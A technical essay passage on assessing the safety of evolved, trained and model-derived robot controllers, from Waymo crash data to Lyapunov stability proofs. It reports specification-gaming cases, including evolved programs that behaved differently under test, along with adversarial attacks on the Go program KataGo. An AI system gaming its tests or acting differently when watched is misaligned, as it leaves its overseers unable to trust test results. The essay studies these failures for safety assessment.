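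Driverless taxis have now covered roughly the smaller distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its cars combine trained neural networks with other software and aren't products of evolution or reinforcement learning alone, so their record is better evidence about what road testing can establish than about either method.

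Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes on surface streets in the same areas. It adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury figure because people don't report about a third of injury crashes. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Difference |
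|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The intervals are calculated with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, from the crash counts that Waymo's percentages imply (about 183, 80 and 3). At the human benchmark rate, there would have been about 58 serious crashes instead of about 3. Even at the top of its interval, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 85% below the benchmark.

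These intervals cover only chance variation, and the comparison could be wrong in other ways. Waymo can't classify a crash as serious until it gets the police report, and with only three such crashes on record, a few late reports would change the rate considerably. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Nobody inside the car could be injured on those miles, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics object to comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old. They think the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking.

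Waymo did this analysis itself, using methods it has published in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, separately studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. With 64 crashes, the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 1.0 to 1.6, so chance can't explain the difference.

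The IIHS result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. It is also not fully independent, because it relies on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the federal data were not good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless cars became widespread.

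Together these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars, averaged over the versions and cities in the data, have injured fewer people per mile on surface streets than human drivers do. They don't yet show whether the cars kill fewer people. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company hasn't driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. At its recent pace, Waymo will have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July 2026, but that figure requires a record without deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a local news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. The robotaxi may not have been to blame, but the human death rate includes such cases too, so this death counts and raises the required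 distance to about 435 million miles.

The record is also weaker for any single version of the software. Waymo added about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. If it replaced the software every month and one version had no serious crashes, the zero-failure rule would put that version's rate below 0.18 per million miles, only slightly better than the human benchmark of 0.21. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car enthusiasts' website AutoSpies, reports that the fleet runs two generations of the driving system and that Waymo changed the software between September and November. Pooling the miles therefore assumes that the new versions are at least as safe as the old ones.

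Waymo's freeway service shows what happens when a system is used beyond the conditions it was tested in. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, and returned to the freeways in July. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars had entered an active closure near Burlingame and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo had also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

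Waymo said its cars hit nothing on the freeway and nobody was hurt. The incidents would therefore not appear in a table of crashes, although a car driving towards road workers is plainly in a hazardous state. According to Infobae, Koopman says combined safety statistics can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. That criticism seems too harsh for the surface-street figures, which IIHS has partly confirmed, but it is a fair warning against using them to predict behaviour on another kind of road.

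The cars have driven far too little to demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours, less than a 270th of what the zero-failure rule requires. Even if the cars had had no serious crashes, the record would support a claim of only about one per 3.6 million hours. Harper's objection is right about the most demanding targets, though it applies equally to hand-written software. It fails for targets near the human rate of injury crashes, because a large fleet can drive enough to demonstrate those within a few years.

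However, somebody has to approve the fleet before it can accumulate these miles. Waymo calls its crash figures "retrospective validation" and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. A hospital considering its first ten robots is in the same position, because most of the hours needed to tell whether they are safe will come after they start working among patients.

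## What an analyst can say about an evolved or trained controller

A hospital that has to approve its robots before they have a track record relies on an analyst to examine the controller and work out how it might fail. Harper's reasoning objection is easier to test as an engineering claim about this work, namely that an analyst can say less about an evolved or trained controller than about one an engineer designed.

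### What failure analysis needs

If the robot turns towards a nurse when it should turn away, the analyst has to find the cause, such as a faulty range reading or a mistake in one module. She can work back from the wrong command or forwards from a suspected fault, and both are easier if the controller consists of modules that stop a fault from spreading. She also needs to know which part is responsible for each safety requirement, such as the part that slows the robot down near the charger.

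Harper and Winfield chose their architecture on similar grounds. They reviewed seven behaviour-based designs, including one built from neural networks, and mainly asked how easily an analyst could trace causes through each. They also wanted simple modules that keep faults from spreading. After giving these criteria, they add that inductive inference is not logically sound.

### A table with 256 entries

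Their example of a traceable module is a table for docking. Its two inputs give the robot's position relative to the charger, in four bits each. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the table has 16 × 16 = 256 entries, each of which is an action. If the table covers a 3.2-metre square of floor, each entry applies to a 20-centimetre square.

An analyst can print this table on one sheet of paper. If the robot turns the wrong way, she can use the robot's position to find the entry responsible. If a requirement limits the robot's speed in the row of squares next to the charger, she checks 16 entries. She can also work through every case in which one input bit sticks. Each of the eight bits can stick at 0 or 1, which makes 16 faults. With 256 positions for each fault, a program has to list only 4,096 commands. If she finds a wrong entry, she can correct it without changing the other 255.

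Suppose the developers train a neural network to do the same job with the same two inputs. The analyst can run the network on all 256 positions and write down its commands. If the network has no memory, her list describes its behaviour completely, and she can check it as she would the table. She may not know why the network gives those commands, but she can tell whether they meet the requirement. Learning alone therefore doesn't make a controller impossible to analyse.

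Checking every combination of inputs becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Floreano and Mondada's homing network had twelve inputs. At four bits each, they have 2⁴⁸ possible combinations, or about 281 trillion, and a computer checking a million per second would take nine years. The delivery vehicle that Imrie and colleagues trained in 2025 had 48 range readings, which would have about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations at the same resolution. If a network also has memory, the same readings can produce different commands at different times, so checking every combination of readings would not be enough.

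| Question | Table with 256 entries | Network with 48 range readings |
|---|---|---|
| What caused a wrong command? | One entry | Many connection strengths acting together |
| Does any input break the requirement? | Check every entry | Too many inputs to check one by one |
| What if an input bit sticks? | List 4,096 commands | Try a selection of cases |
| What will a repair change? | One entry | Possibly any command |

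Nobody could write a table for 48 readings either. An engineer would divide the job, perhaps into a program that reduces the readings to the position of the nearest obstacle and a small table that chooses an action from that position. This loses information, so the table can't distinguish a child from a laundry basket, but the analyst can check each part against its stated job. A trained network may contain similar parts, but nobody has labelled them.

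### Thompson's circuit

The parts of an evolved controller may not even work as their manufacturer intended. Thompson (1997), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a configuration for a programmable chip, which is an array of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can set. He used a corner of the chip measuring ten by ten cells, with 1,800 bits describing each candidate and 50 candidates in each generation. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other.

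An engineer would normally time the tones against a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell passes on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a million. To score a candidate, the computer loaded it onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and compared the average output voltages for the two tones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

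Thompson then investigated which cells the circuit needed. A program picked a cell at random and held its output constant. If the circuit still worked, the program kept that output constant and tried another cell. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet holding one of these constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. An analyst working from the wiring diagram would have wrongly concluded that a fault in those cells was harmless.

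The circuit also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. When he loaded the same configuration onto a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, and another hundred generations of evolution there restored perfect performance. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures, so that a candidate would have to work on all of them to score well.

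A controller that runs as ordinary software can't exploit stray coupling in this way, because the processor's designers made sure its gates behave as logic gates. More generally, selection preserves anything that raises the score, including effects that no diagram shows.

### Behaviour that nobody specified

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, gathered other surprises from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. They published 32 anecdotes, selected from 90 submissions. Four of them bear on safety:

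- Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping that they would evolve ways to walk. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over.
- A program for repairing software had to fix a faulty sorting routine. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as being in order.
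- Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost at once, he got candidates with nearly perfect scores. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.
- Charles Ofria tested each mutant of a self-copying program separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. He gave them the same inputs in every test. Eventually the survivors stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, and copied themselves faster everywhere else.

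These stories can't show how often such things happen, because the editors chose them for being surprising. But Lehman and colleagues think researchers are most often surprised by the difference between what they meant to select and what they selected. The last story is the most troubling for an assessor. Nobody wanted programs that behaved differently under test, but Ofria's procedure rewarded them, and their test results were a poor guide to their normal behaviour.

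### Why a reward is not a safety requirement

A fitness function or reward ranks controllers rather than ruling some out, as a safety requirement does. The difference matters even if the designers anticipated the hazard and included a penalty for it.

Suppose a learning program compares two policies for the hospital robot. The cautious policy slows down at every doorway and never hits anybody. The bold policy doesn't slow down, which saves five seconds per docking, but it hits somebody once in 10,000 dockings. The designers award one point for each second saved and subtract 10,000 points for a collision. On average, the bold policy gains 5 points per docking for speed and loses 1 for collisions, so it scores 4 points more than the cautious policy. A program that maximises the average score will select it. With that policy, ten robots that each dock eight times a day would hit about three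 people a year.

The designers can increase the penalty. If a policy gains g points per docking and collides with probability q, it comes out ahead whenever

g > qC,

where C is the penalty for a collision. The bold policy loses its advantage once C exceeds 50,000. But a policy that saved the same time and hit somebody once in a million dockings would keep its advantage until C exceeded 5 million. Any finite penalty puts a price on a collision, and a policy that saves enough time can pay it. A requirement that fewer than one docking in 10 million ends in a collision has no such price.

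The program also can't learn from collisions unless they occur in its trials. Suppose that the designers set the penalty at 100,000, twice what they need, and the program tries the bold policy for 5,000 dockings. The probability that no collision occurs is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. Without a collision, the bold policy still appears to be 5 points better, and the program adopts it. A single collision would have lowered the bold policy's average score by 20 points per docking, making it appear worse.

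Very large penalties also cause problems. Bragg and Habli warn that an overprotective choice of cost and reward could limit the benefits of reinforcement learning. For example, the robot might learn to stay in its parking place. Some learning methods maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Such a limit is closer to a safety requirement, but the program estimates the average from its own trials and can underestimate the effect of a rare disaster.

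The safest course is to write the requirements separately from the reward and check the finished controller against them, as Imrie and colleagues did. Their reward penalised collisions heavily, but the trained vehicle still failed two of the three requirements in the harder trials. They could not have learned this from the reward alone, because it contained no limit for the vehicle to exceed.

### Leaving the simulator

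Developers usually train a robot in simulation first, because an untrained policy would crash a real one repeatedly. Errors in the simulator can then shape the controller. In one case Lehman and colleagues describe, a simulator used longer time steps for soft robots made of fewer cells. The robots that evolved had very few cells and sank slightly into the floor between steps. The simulator pushed them back up, and the repeated pushes made them vibrate quickly across the ground. A real robot with the same body and controller would not receive these pushes.

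The gap between simulation and reality is sometimes smaller. In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera, the same small robot that Floreano and Mondada used, and then installed them on a real one. The controllers behaved almost identically there when the simulation had included a realistic amount of sensor and motor noise, and less so when it had included too little or too much. This is encouraging for simple tasks, but building the simulation required careful measurements of the real robot.

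More powerful learning methods have not removed the problem. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Gavra, 2023) combines evolution with reinforcement learning to control a simulated aircraft with faults such as iced wings or a partly broken elevator. According to Gavra, methods that train a policy offline for performance often produce very noisy commands, which widen the gap between simulation and reality and make the policy harder to use on a real aircraft. Gavra therefore measured how smooth the commands were as well as how accurately the aircraft followed its course.

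Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running the controller on a real robot, but only in the situations they try. To predict where else the gap will matter, they would need to know which features of the simulation the controller relies on, such as the exact friction of the floor, and nobody knows that about an unexplained network.

### Superhuman programs that lose to a weak player

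A controller can have an excellent average record and still fail badly in a situation it rarely meets. The best evidence comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program trained by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo.

Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against a version that didn't look ahead. The team blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The new attacker used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72%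 when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Yet the attackers lose to human amateurs.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training, after which it never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, it won 92% of games. They then alternated between training a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the final defender, beat it in 81% of games. Finally, they replaced KataGo's network with a different type, which also lost to ring attacks. Their tests covered KataGo versions up to May 2024.

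Patients won't spend weeks looking for a way to make a robot fail, so these win rates don't predict how often it would fail. But robots can be vulnerable to such attacks. Wang and colleagues mention earlier ones on policies for simulated robots, in which the attacker could often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions.

For an analyst, the failed repairs are more worrying than the original weakness. The defenders knew which behaviour was wrong and could generate as many examples of it as they wanted. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the attack. But nobody could find and correct a faulty entry in the network, so the defenders had to retrain it and hope it would generalise from the examples.

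### Hidden faults in hand-written code

Supporters of learned controllers can reply that hand-written software has hidden faults too, and the evolution anecdotes support this reply. Feldt's candidates exploited a mistake in a human-written simulator. In the video game NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk up vertical walls. In a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas, an evolved five-in-a-row player won many games by choosing squares extremely far away. The opposing programs, written by other students, ran out of memory when they tried to expand their record of the board to include the distant square.

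All this code had seemed to work until an evolved program produced inputs that the code's programmers had not considered. An engineer can therefore write a controller without anyone understanding everything it will do. Evolution can help with this problem, and Feldt's experience led to research on using it to find bugs in conventional software.

However, people could usually find the cause of such a bug and fix it. Feldt traced his perfect scores to the calculation of one force, while the KataGo defenders could describe their program's mistake but not remove it. Fixing the bug wasn't always enough. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and got one in which all the atoms occupied the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the project.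 An analyst who can trace each fault can repair it more easily, but still doesn't know how many faults remain.

### A safety argument built on reward and cost

Another reply is to make the choice of reward part of the safety case. Bragg and Habli proposed an outline of such an argument in 2018, mainly for systems that keep learning in service. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, and four claims support it:

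- The system's current configuration is safe.
- When the system changes its behaviour in response to reward or cost, it introduces no new hazard.
- If it can't make such a change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

The choice of reward and cost is relevant to the first two claims. For the hospital robot, the developers would explain why they chose a penalty of 10,000 points for collisions, what they gave up in speed, and who agreed to that trade-off. This would be useful to an assessor, who could object to the penalty before anyone trained the robot. But it would only explain what the developers encouraged the robot to do, and they would still need evidence that the resulting policy is safe. Bragg and Habli leave all four claims undeveloped and place the evidence for them outside the scope of their paper.

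They also recommend watching for early signs that the system is moving towards a hazardous state, so that it can act before an accident. For the hospital robot, one sign might be braking later than it did last month. But they acknowledge that choosing such signs requires the ability to understand and explain how the system behaves. Their argument therefore depends on some of the traceability that a trained network lacks.

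### Looking inside a trained policy

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. One method, which resembles Thompson's, is to change or disable part of the network and observe how its behaviour changes. Another is to train a probe, a small program that estimates a particular fact from the network's internal activity. A probe on the hospital robot might indicate where the policy represents the nearest person as standing.

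Sometimes an analyst can explain a controller completely. In one case collected by Lehman and colleagues, researchers evolved networks that were supposed to learn which simulated foods were poisonous. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, so they were simple enough for the researchers to work out how they succeeded. Food and poison had always alternated, and the networks only had to reverse their response each time. The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order.

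Researchers have partly explained some larger policies. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a policy trained by reinforcement learning to move a mouse through a simulated maze to a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels, or groups of units, that tracked the location of the cheese. By altering the activity in these channels, they could only partly control where the mouse went, because other parts of the network also represented the goal. An analyst could use such a result to trace a wrong turn to a misplaced goal, though a mouse in this maze is much simpler than a robot in a corridor.

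A probe can also mislead. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested networks that generate chess moves, using adversaries that tried to provoke an illegal move. The most effective adversary steered directly towards an illegal move. Another targeted the board position that a probe read from the network, and it was sometimes less effective than the mildest baseline. The paper infers a "weak causal link" between whether that board position is correct and whether the network's next move is legal. Similarly, a probe might show that the hospital robot's policy represents a nurse's location correctly, while the decision to brake depends mostly on something else. To rule that out, the analyst has to alter the representation and check that the braking changes.

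It may be possible to train networks that are easier to analyse. One reason neural networks are hard to read is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so each unit helps represent several unrelated features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that small experimental networks with more superposition were easier to fool. Training them on deliberately misleading inputs made them harder to fool and reduced the superposition. If this holds for large control policies, the same training could make those policies more reliable and easier to trace. However, similar training left KataGo with its main weakness, which is a reason for caution.

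These methods can help an analyst find faults and choose better tests. They don't yet let her trace any given wrong command issued by a large policy to its cause, as she could with the docking table.

### Induction or opacity

Two imaginary controllers help separate the effects of induction from those of opacity. In the first, an evolutionary program fills in the 256 entries of the docking table. This controller is a product of inductive inference by Harper and Winfield's account, but the analyst can still check, without running trials, that every entry obeys the speed limit. She can do so even though nobody can explain why evolution produced one permitted action rather than another.

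In the second case, an engineer uses equations of motion to calculate the right action for each of several billion states. The full table doesn't fit in the robot's memory, so she trains a neural network to approximate it. She deduced the actions, but the network will get some wrong, and an analyst can't trace those errors to a step in her calculation. Most assessors would probably find the evolved table easier to approve.

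Premise 4 is therefore wrong about what hampers the analyst. The difficulty arises when a controller is too complicated to trace or has no stated requirement to check it against. Both problems are common in learned controllers, so Harper and Winfield's warning is still useful. People turn to learning mainly when a task has too many inputs for a table, and they can complete a learning project with only a score to define success.

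The missing requirements are the easier problem to fix. The developers of an evolved robot can write "the robot must brake before a person is within 1.5 metres" on the first day of the project and test every candidate against it. But if the network takes 48 range readings, they still need a way to establish that it obeys the rule for readings they never tested.

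## Controllers derived from a model, and what the proofs assume

A proof can cover sensor readings that nobody has tested. Harper's fifth premise is that engineers can obtain such proofs by deriving the controller from a model, and that neither of his objections to learned controllers applies to derived ones. The method he and Winfield published in 2006 is a good test of this premise because they designed it for safety-critical systems and listed its gaps.

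### Tables with blank entries

In the subsumption architecture that Harper and Winfield adopted, a switch on the line to the motors replaces a lower-priority module's command whenever a higher-priority module sends one. Otherwise, the lower module's command passes through. A module with a command for every state would therefore permanently block every module below it.

Harper and Winfield wanted to store as many modules as possible as motor schemas, tables of actions like the 256-entry docking table. Some entries in a higher-priority module have to be blank. Suppose the hospital robot's docking module has priority over a module that patrols the corridor. If patrolling is already taking the robot towards the charger, the docking module doesn't need to intervene. The designer needs a rule for leaving entries blank without losing the guarantee that the robot docks. Harper and Winfield based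 their rule on Lyapunov's theory of stability.

### What Lyapunov's theorem requires

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published his theory in 1892. Let x be the state of the system, measured from the goal, and let the system obey dx/dt = f(x), with f(0) = 0 so that it stays at the goal once it gets there. The engineer looks for a smooth function V that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else in some region around it. What follows depends on how V changes:

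- If V never rises along any path in the region, the goal is marginally stable. The system stays within any chosen distance of the goal, provided it starts close enough.
- If V falls along every path, except at the goal itself, the goal is asymptotically stable. A system that starts close enough also converges on the goal.

For example, if dx/dt = −x³ and V = x², then dV/dt = −2x⁴, which is negative everywhere except at the goal, so the engineer knows that the system converges without having to solve the equation. But the theorem doesn't limit how long this takes. A robot that obeyed this equation, with distances in metres and times in seconds, would take 50 seconds to get from one metre away to ten centimetres, and 83 minutes to get within one centimetre, by which time its battery might have run out.

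A measure that never rises doesn't by itself prove convergence. If a spring pulled the robot towards the charger without friction, the robot's energy would stay constant and it would swing back and forth forever. With friction the robot does settle, but its energy stops falling for an instant at each end of the swing, so the stricter condition fails. LaSalle's principle covers this case. As Ögren, Backlund and colleagues state it in *Autonomous UCAV Strike Missions using Behavior Control Lyapunov Functions*, the system converges if the only path that can remain among the states where V has stopped falling is the one that stays at the goal. The robot meets this condition because the spring pulls it away from each end of the swing.

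A measure can fall at every moment and still never reach zero. For instance, V = 1 + e^(−t) always falls but stays above 1. Lyapunov's stricter condition excludes this when f is continuous, because V then has a minimum rate of fall between any two levels above zero. A table whose actions jump from one entry to the next doesn't guarantee such a minimum. Ögren and colleagues, who were designing a controller for an unmanned combat aircraft, avoided the problem by requiring V to be able to fall at a fixed rate ε or faster whenever it is at least b. With the right commands, V then reaches b within (V₀ − b)/ε seconds, where V₀ is its starting value. This time limit applies only to reaching a region around the goal. If V starts at 3, b is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the limit is 14.5 seconds.

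### Letting the measure rise

Motors exert forces, so they can't reverse a rolling robot instantly. If the robot is rolling away from the charger, its distance from the charger will grow for a while whatever the controller commands. Harper and Winfield therefore extended the theory to allow V to rise, provided the rise is slowing fast enough.

Suppose that V starts at V₀ and is rising at the rate s, and that this rate drops by at least a every second. After t seconds V is rising at no more than s − at, so

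V(t) ≤ V₀ + st − ½at².

The right-hand side peaks when t = s/a, at

V₀ + s²/(2a).

If V₀ = 1, s = 2 and a = 1, then V can't exceed 3, which it could reach after two seconds. This bound is the stopping-distance formula with V in place of distance.

The formula in the 2006 paper has a sign error. Harper and Winfield define the second rate of change as negative (−1 in this example), but they add the fraction when they should subtract it. The peak then comes out as 1 − 2 = −1, which is impossible for a measure that is never negative. The error appears in both the main text and the appendix, and a program that checks proofs would have caught it. Ignoring the minus sign of the second rate of change corrects the formula, and the theorem's bound is unaffected. But the method also uses the formula in reverse, to calculate where the system may start. If the table covers states with V up to 3, the system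 has to start with V no higher than 1. With the printed signs, the limit would be 5, which is outside the table.

A more serious problem arises near the goal. Let x be the robot's distance from the charger, v its speed and u its acceleration, and let V = x². The second time derivative of V is 2v² + 2xu. The motors affect it only through the term 2xu, which shrinks as the robot approaches the charger. If the motors can accelerate the robot by at most half a metre per second squared and the designer chooses a = 0.1, a momentarily stationary robot can satisfy the condition only if it is at least ten centimetres from the charger. A smaller a reduces this distance, but not to zero. Harper and Winfield's theorem about convergence requires the condition wherever V isn't falling, so with this measure it can't prove that the robot gets all the way to the charger.

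The classical theorem can often handle momentum if the measure includes speed. For example, if the controller sets the acceleration to u = −x − v, and V = x² + xv + v², then dV/dt = −V, so V falls everywhere except at the goal. The main advantage of the second-order theorem is that the designer can use it to work out which entries can be blank. A module needs to act only in states where V isn't already falling.

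### Direct Lyapunov Design

Engineers usually start with a controller and look for a V that proves it stable. Harper and Winfield (2002), in *Direct Lyapunov design*, reversed this by choosing V first and searching for a controller to fit it. They tried the procedure on a simulated inverted pendulum, which falls over unless something keeps balancing it. The 2006 version has six steps:

1. Obtain a model of how the machine moves in response to each command.
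2. Choose the goal and the region around it that the module has to handle.
3. Lay a grid of points over the region.
4. At each point, choose the action that makes the second rate of change of V most negative. Record the values of s and a.
5. Build a table in which each grid point stands for the states around it.
6. Use the peak formula to calculate how low V must be at the start for the system to stay inside the region.

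Suppose one grid point represents the hospital robot 1 metre from the charger and rolling away at 0.5 m/s. With V = x², V is rising at a rate of 1. The available accelerations are 0.5 m/s² away from the charger, zero, and 0.5 m/s² towards it. They give V second rates of change of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the program enters the acceleration towards the charger in the table. The peak formula then limits V to 1 + 1²/(2 × 0.5) = 2, or a distance of 1.41 metres. This bound is cautious, because the robot would actually stop at 1.25 metres.

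Step 4 is a search. Like an evolutionary program, it scores candidate actions and keeps the best, but its score comes from the model and has a known connection to the goal, and an assessor can recalculate any entry.

### Which module gets priority

While a higher-priority module acts, the modules below it lose control of the motors. Harper and Winfield give priority to the modules that are active least often, and prove that this ordering minimises the share of its activity that each module loses. If a module that is active 75% of the time overrides one that is active 12.5% of the time, the second loses 75% of its activity. If they swap places, the busier module loses only 12.5%. The calculation assumes that the modules become active at unrelated times.

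The rule takes no account of danger. In a busy corridor, the hospital robot's module for avoiding people might be active 30% of the time and its docking module only 10%. Because docking is active less often, the rule would let it override avoiding people, which no assessor should accept. Ögren and colleagues had their operator rank the objectives. In their low-risk mode, staying out of range of enemy missiles comes before reaching the target, and in the high-risk mode it comes after. When no command satisfies two objectives at once, their program falls back on the part of the ranking it can still satisfy.

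Minimising interference also doesn't guarantee that it is small enough. Suppose each of two modules halves its own V while in control, and so is stable on its own, but triples the other's. After each has had a turn, both measures are 1.5 times as large, and after ten rounds about 58 times as large. Djapic, Farrell and Dong, in *Unifying Behavior-Based Control Design and Hybrid Stability Theory*, prevented this growth by requiring that each module's V be no higher when the module takes control than it was the previous time. They also ruled out infinitely many switches in a finite time. They met the first requirement by resetting the commands each module follows to match the current state at every switch. Their result assumes a perfect model of the machine.

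Harper and Winfield add protection modules, each of which guards the region where another module's stability result holds. For example, if higher-priority modules are about to drive the robot off the 3.2-metre square covered by its docking table, a protection module steers it back. Protection modules have the reverse order of priority, so those guarding the lowest layers come first. This is a sensible way to enforce a proof's assumptions, but the paper does not prove that a protection module will always succeed.

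### The simulated aircraft

Harper and Winfield tested the whole method on their simulated aircraft, which had the dimensions and aerodynamics of a Cessna 182. The aircraft had to settle into level flight at 67 metres per second. A lower layer controlled its velocity, and a higher layer controlled its attitude, or orientation. Protection modules dealt with conditions such as low airspeed.

The aircraft's attitude converged from a variety of starting conditions on a small region around level flight, but not exactly on level flight. Some paths first moved away from the goal and then turned back, as the second-order theorem allows. The velocity paths began smoothly and became very noisy near the goal. Harper and Winfield thought this was because the velocity modules had a command for every state and so reacted to every disturbance from the other modules. They attributed the failure to reach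 exactly level flight to the same interference.

They equate liveness with asymptotic stability and acknowledge that the complete system achieved only marginal stability, so the result doesn't meet their own definition of liveness, though a pilot might be satisfied with nearly level flight. Their conclusions are also stronger than their method supports. They write that the modules "have been proven to be stable", but in describing the procedure they admit that "stability is not strictly proven", because they calculated it only at the grid points.

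Harper and Winfield did not try to establish safety in the simulation. They proposed defining safety as instability around a hazard, meaning that paths near a hazardous state always move away from it. This definition is too weak, because a robot could run over a patient and then move away. They also planned to develop a theorem that would be more useful, proving that the system never comes closer to the hazard than some calculated distance. Without that theorem, their method could not establish everything stated in premise 5.

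### Closing the gaps in the grid

The step from the grid points to the whole region is open to the reasoning objection. Harper and Winfield thought the step acceptable for their experiments because the system's paths varied smoothly, but an engineer can replace that judgement with a calculation.

Let g(x) be the rate of change of V, which has to be negative. Suppose the grid points are h apart in one dimension and the slope of g is never steeper than L. Every state is within h/2 of a grid point, so g is at most Lh/2 higher at that state than at the nearest grid point. If g is below −Lh/2 at every grid point, it is therefore negative everywhere in between. With a spacing of 0.1 and a slope of at most 4, g must be below −0.2 at every grid point. Each calculation covers only states that share one table entry, where the action is constant, so the jumps in action between entries don't affect the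 bound.

The check fails close to the goal because g approaches zero there. For example, if dx/dt = −x and V = x², then g = −2x², and its slope is never steeper than 4 for distances up to one metre. The check passes at the grid point 0.4 metres from the charger, where g is −0.32, but fails at 0.3 metres, where g is −0.18. It therefore covers the robot until it is 35 centimetres from the charger. The engineer can continue the check closer in with a finer grid, since the slope is gentler near the charger, but needs a separate argument for the last stretch.

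The check takes more computation in higher dimensions. On a square grid with spacing h in n dimensions, the nearest grid point can be h√n/2 away, so the margin rises from 0.2 in one dimension to 0.28 in two. The number of grid points grows much faster. The simulated aircraft has twelve state variables, and 21 values for each would give about 7 × 10¹⁵ combinations. Using separate modules that each depend on only a few variables greatly reduces the number of points to check.

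Given a reliable bound on the slope, the step from the grid to the whole region is deductive, so the reasoning objection does not apply to this step of Harper and Winfield's method. But the same calculation would work for a table filled in by an evolutionary program.

### A proof about a model

All of these proofs are about the model, and only tests can show how well the model fits the real machine, as Harper accepted in 2000.

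Harper and Winfield's simulation assumed that the actuators respond instantly, but a delay can stop a robot from settling at its charger. If the robot's speed towards the charger is u = kx, Lyapunov's theorem proves that it converges for any positive k. If each command takes effect half a second late, however, a standard result about delayed feedback shows that the robot converges only if k times the delay is less than π/2, so k must be below about 3.14 per second. With k = 4, the robot overshoots the charger and moves back and forth in ever wider swings. The original proof is still valid, but it applies only to a robot without the delay. An engineer who thinks of the delay can measure it and add it to the model.

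### The Warsaw overrun

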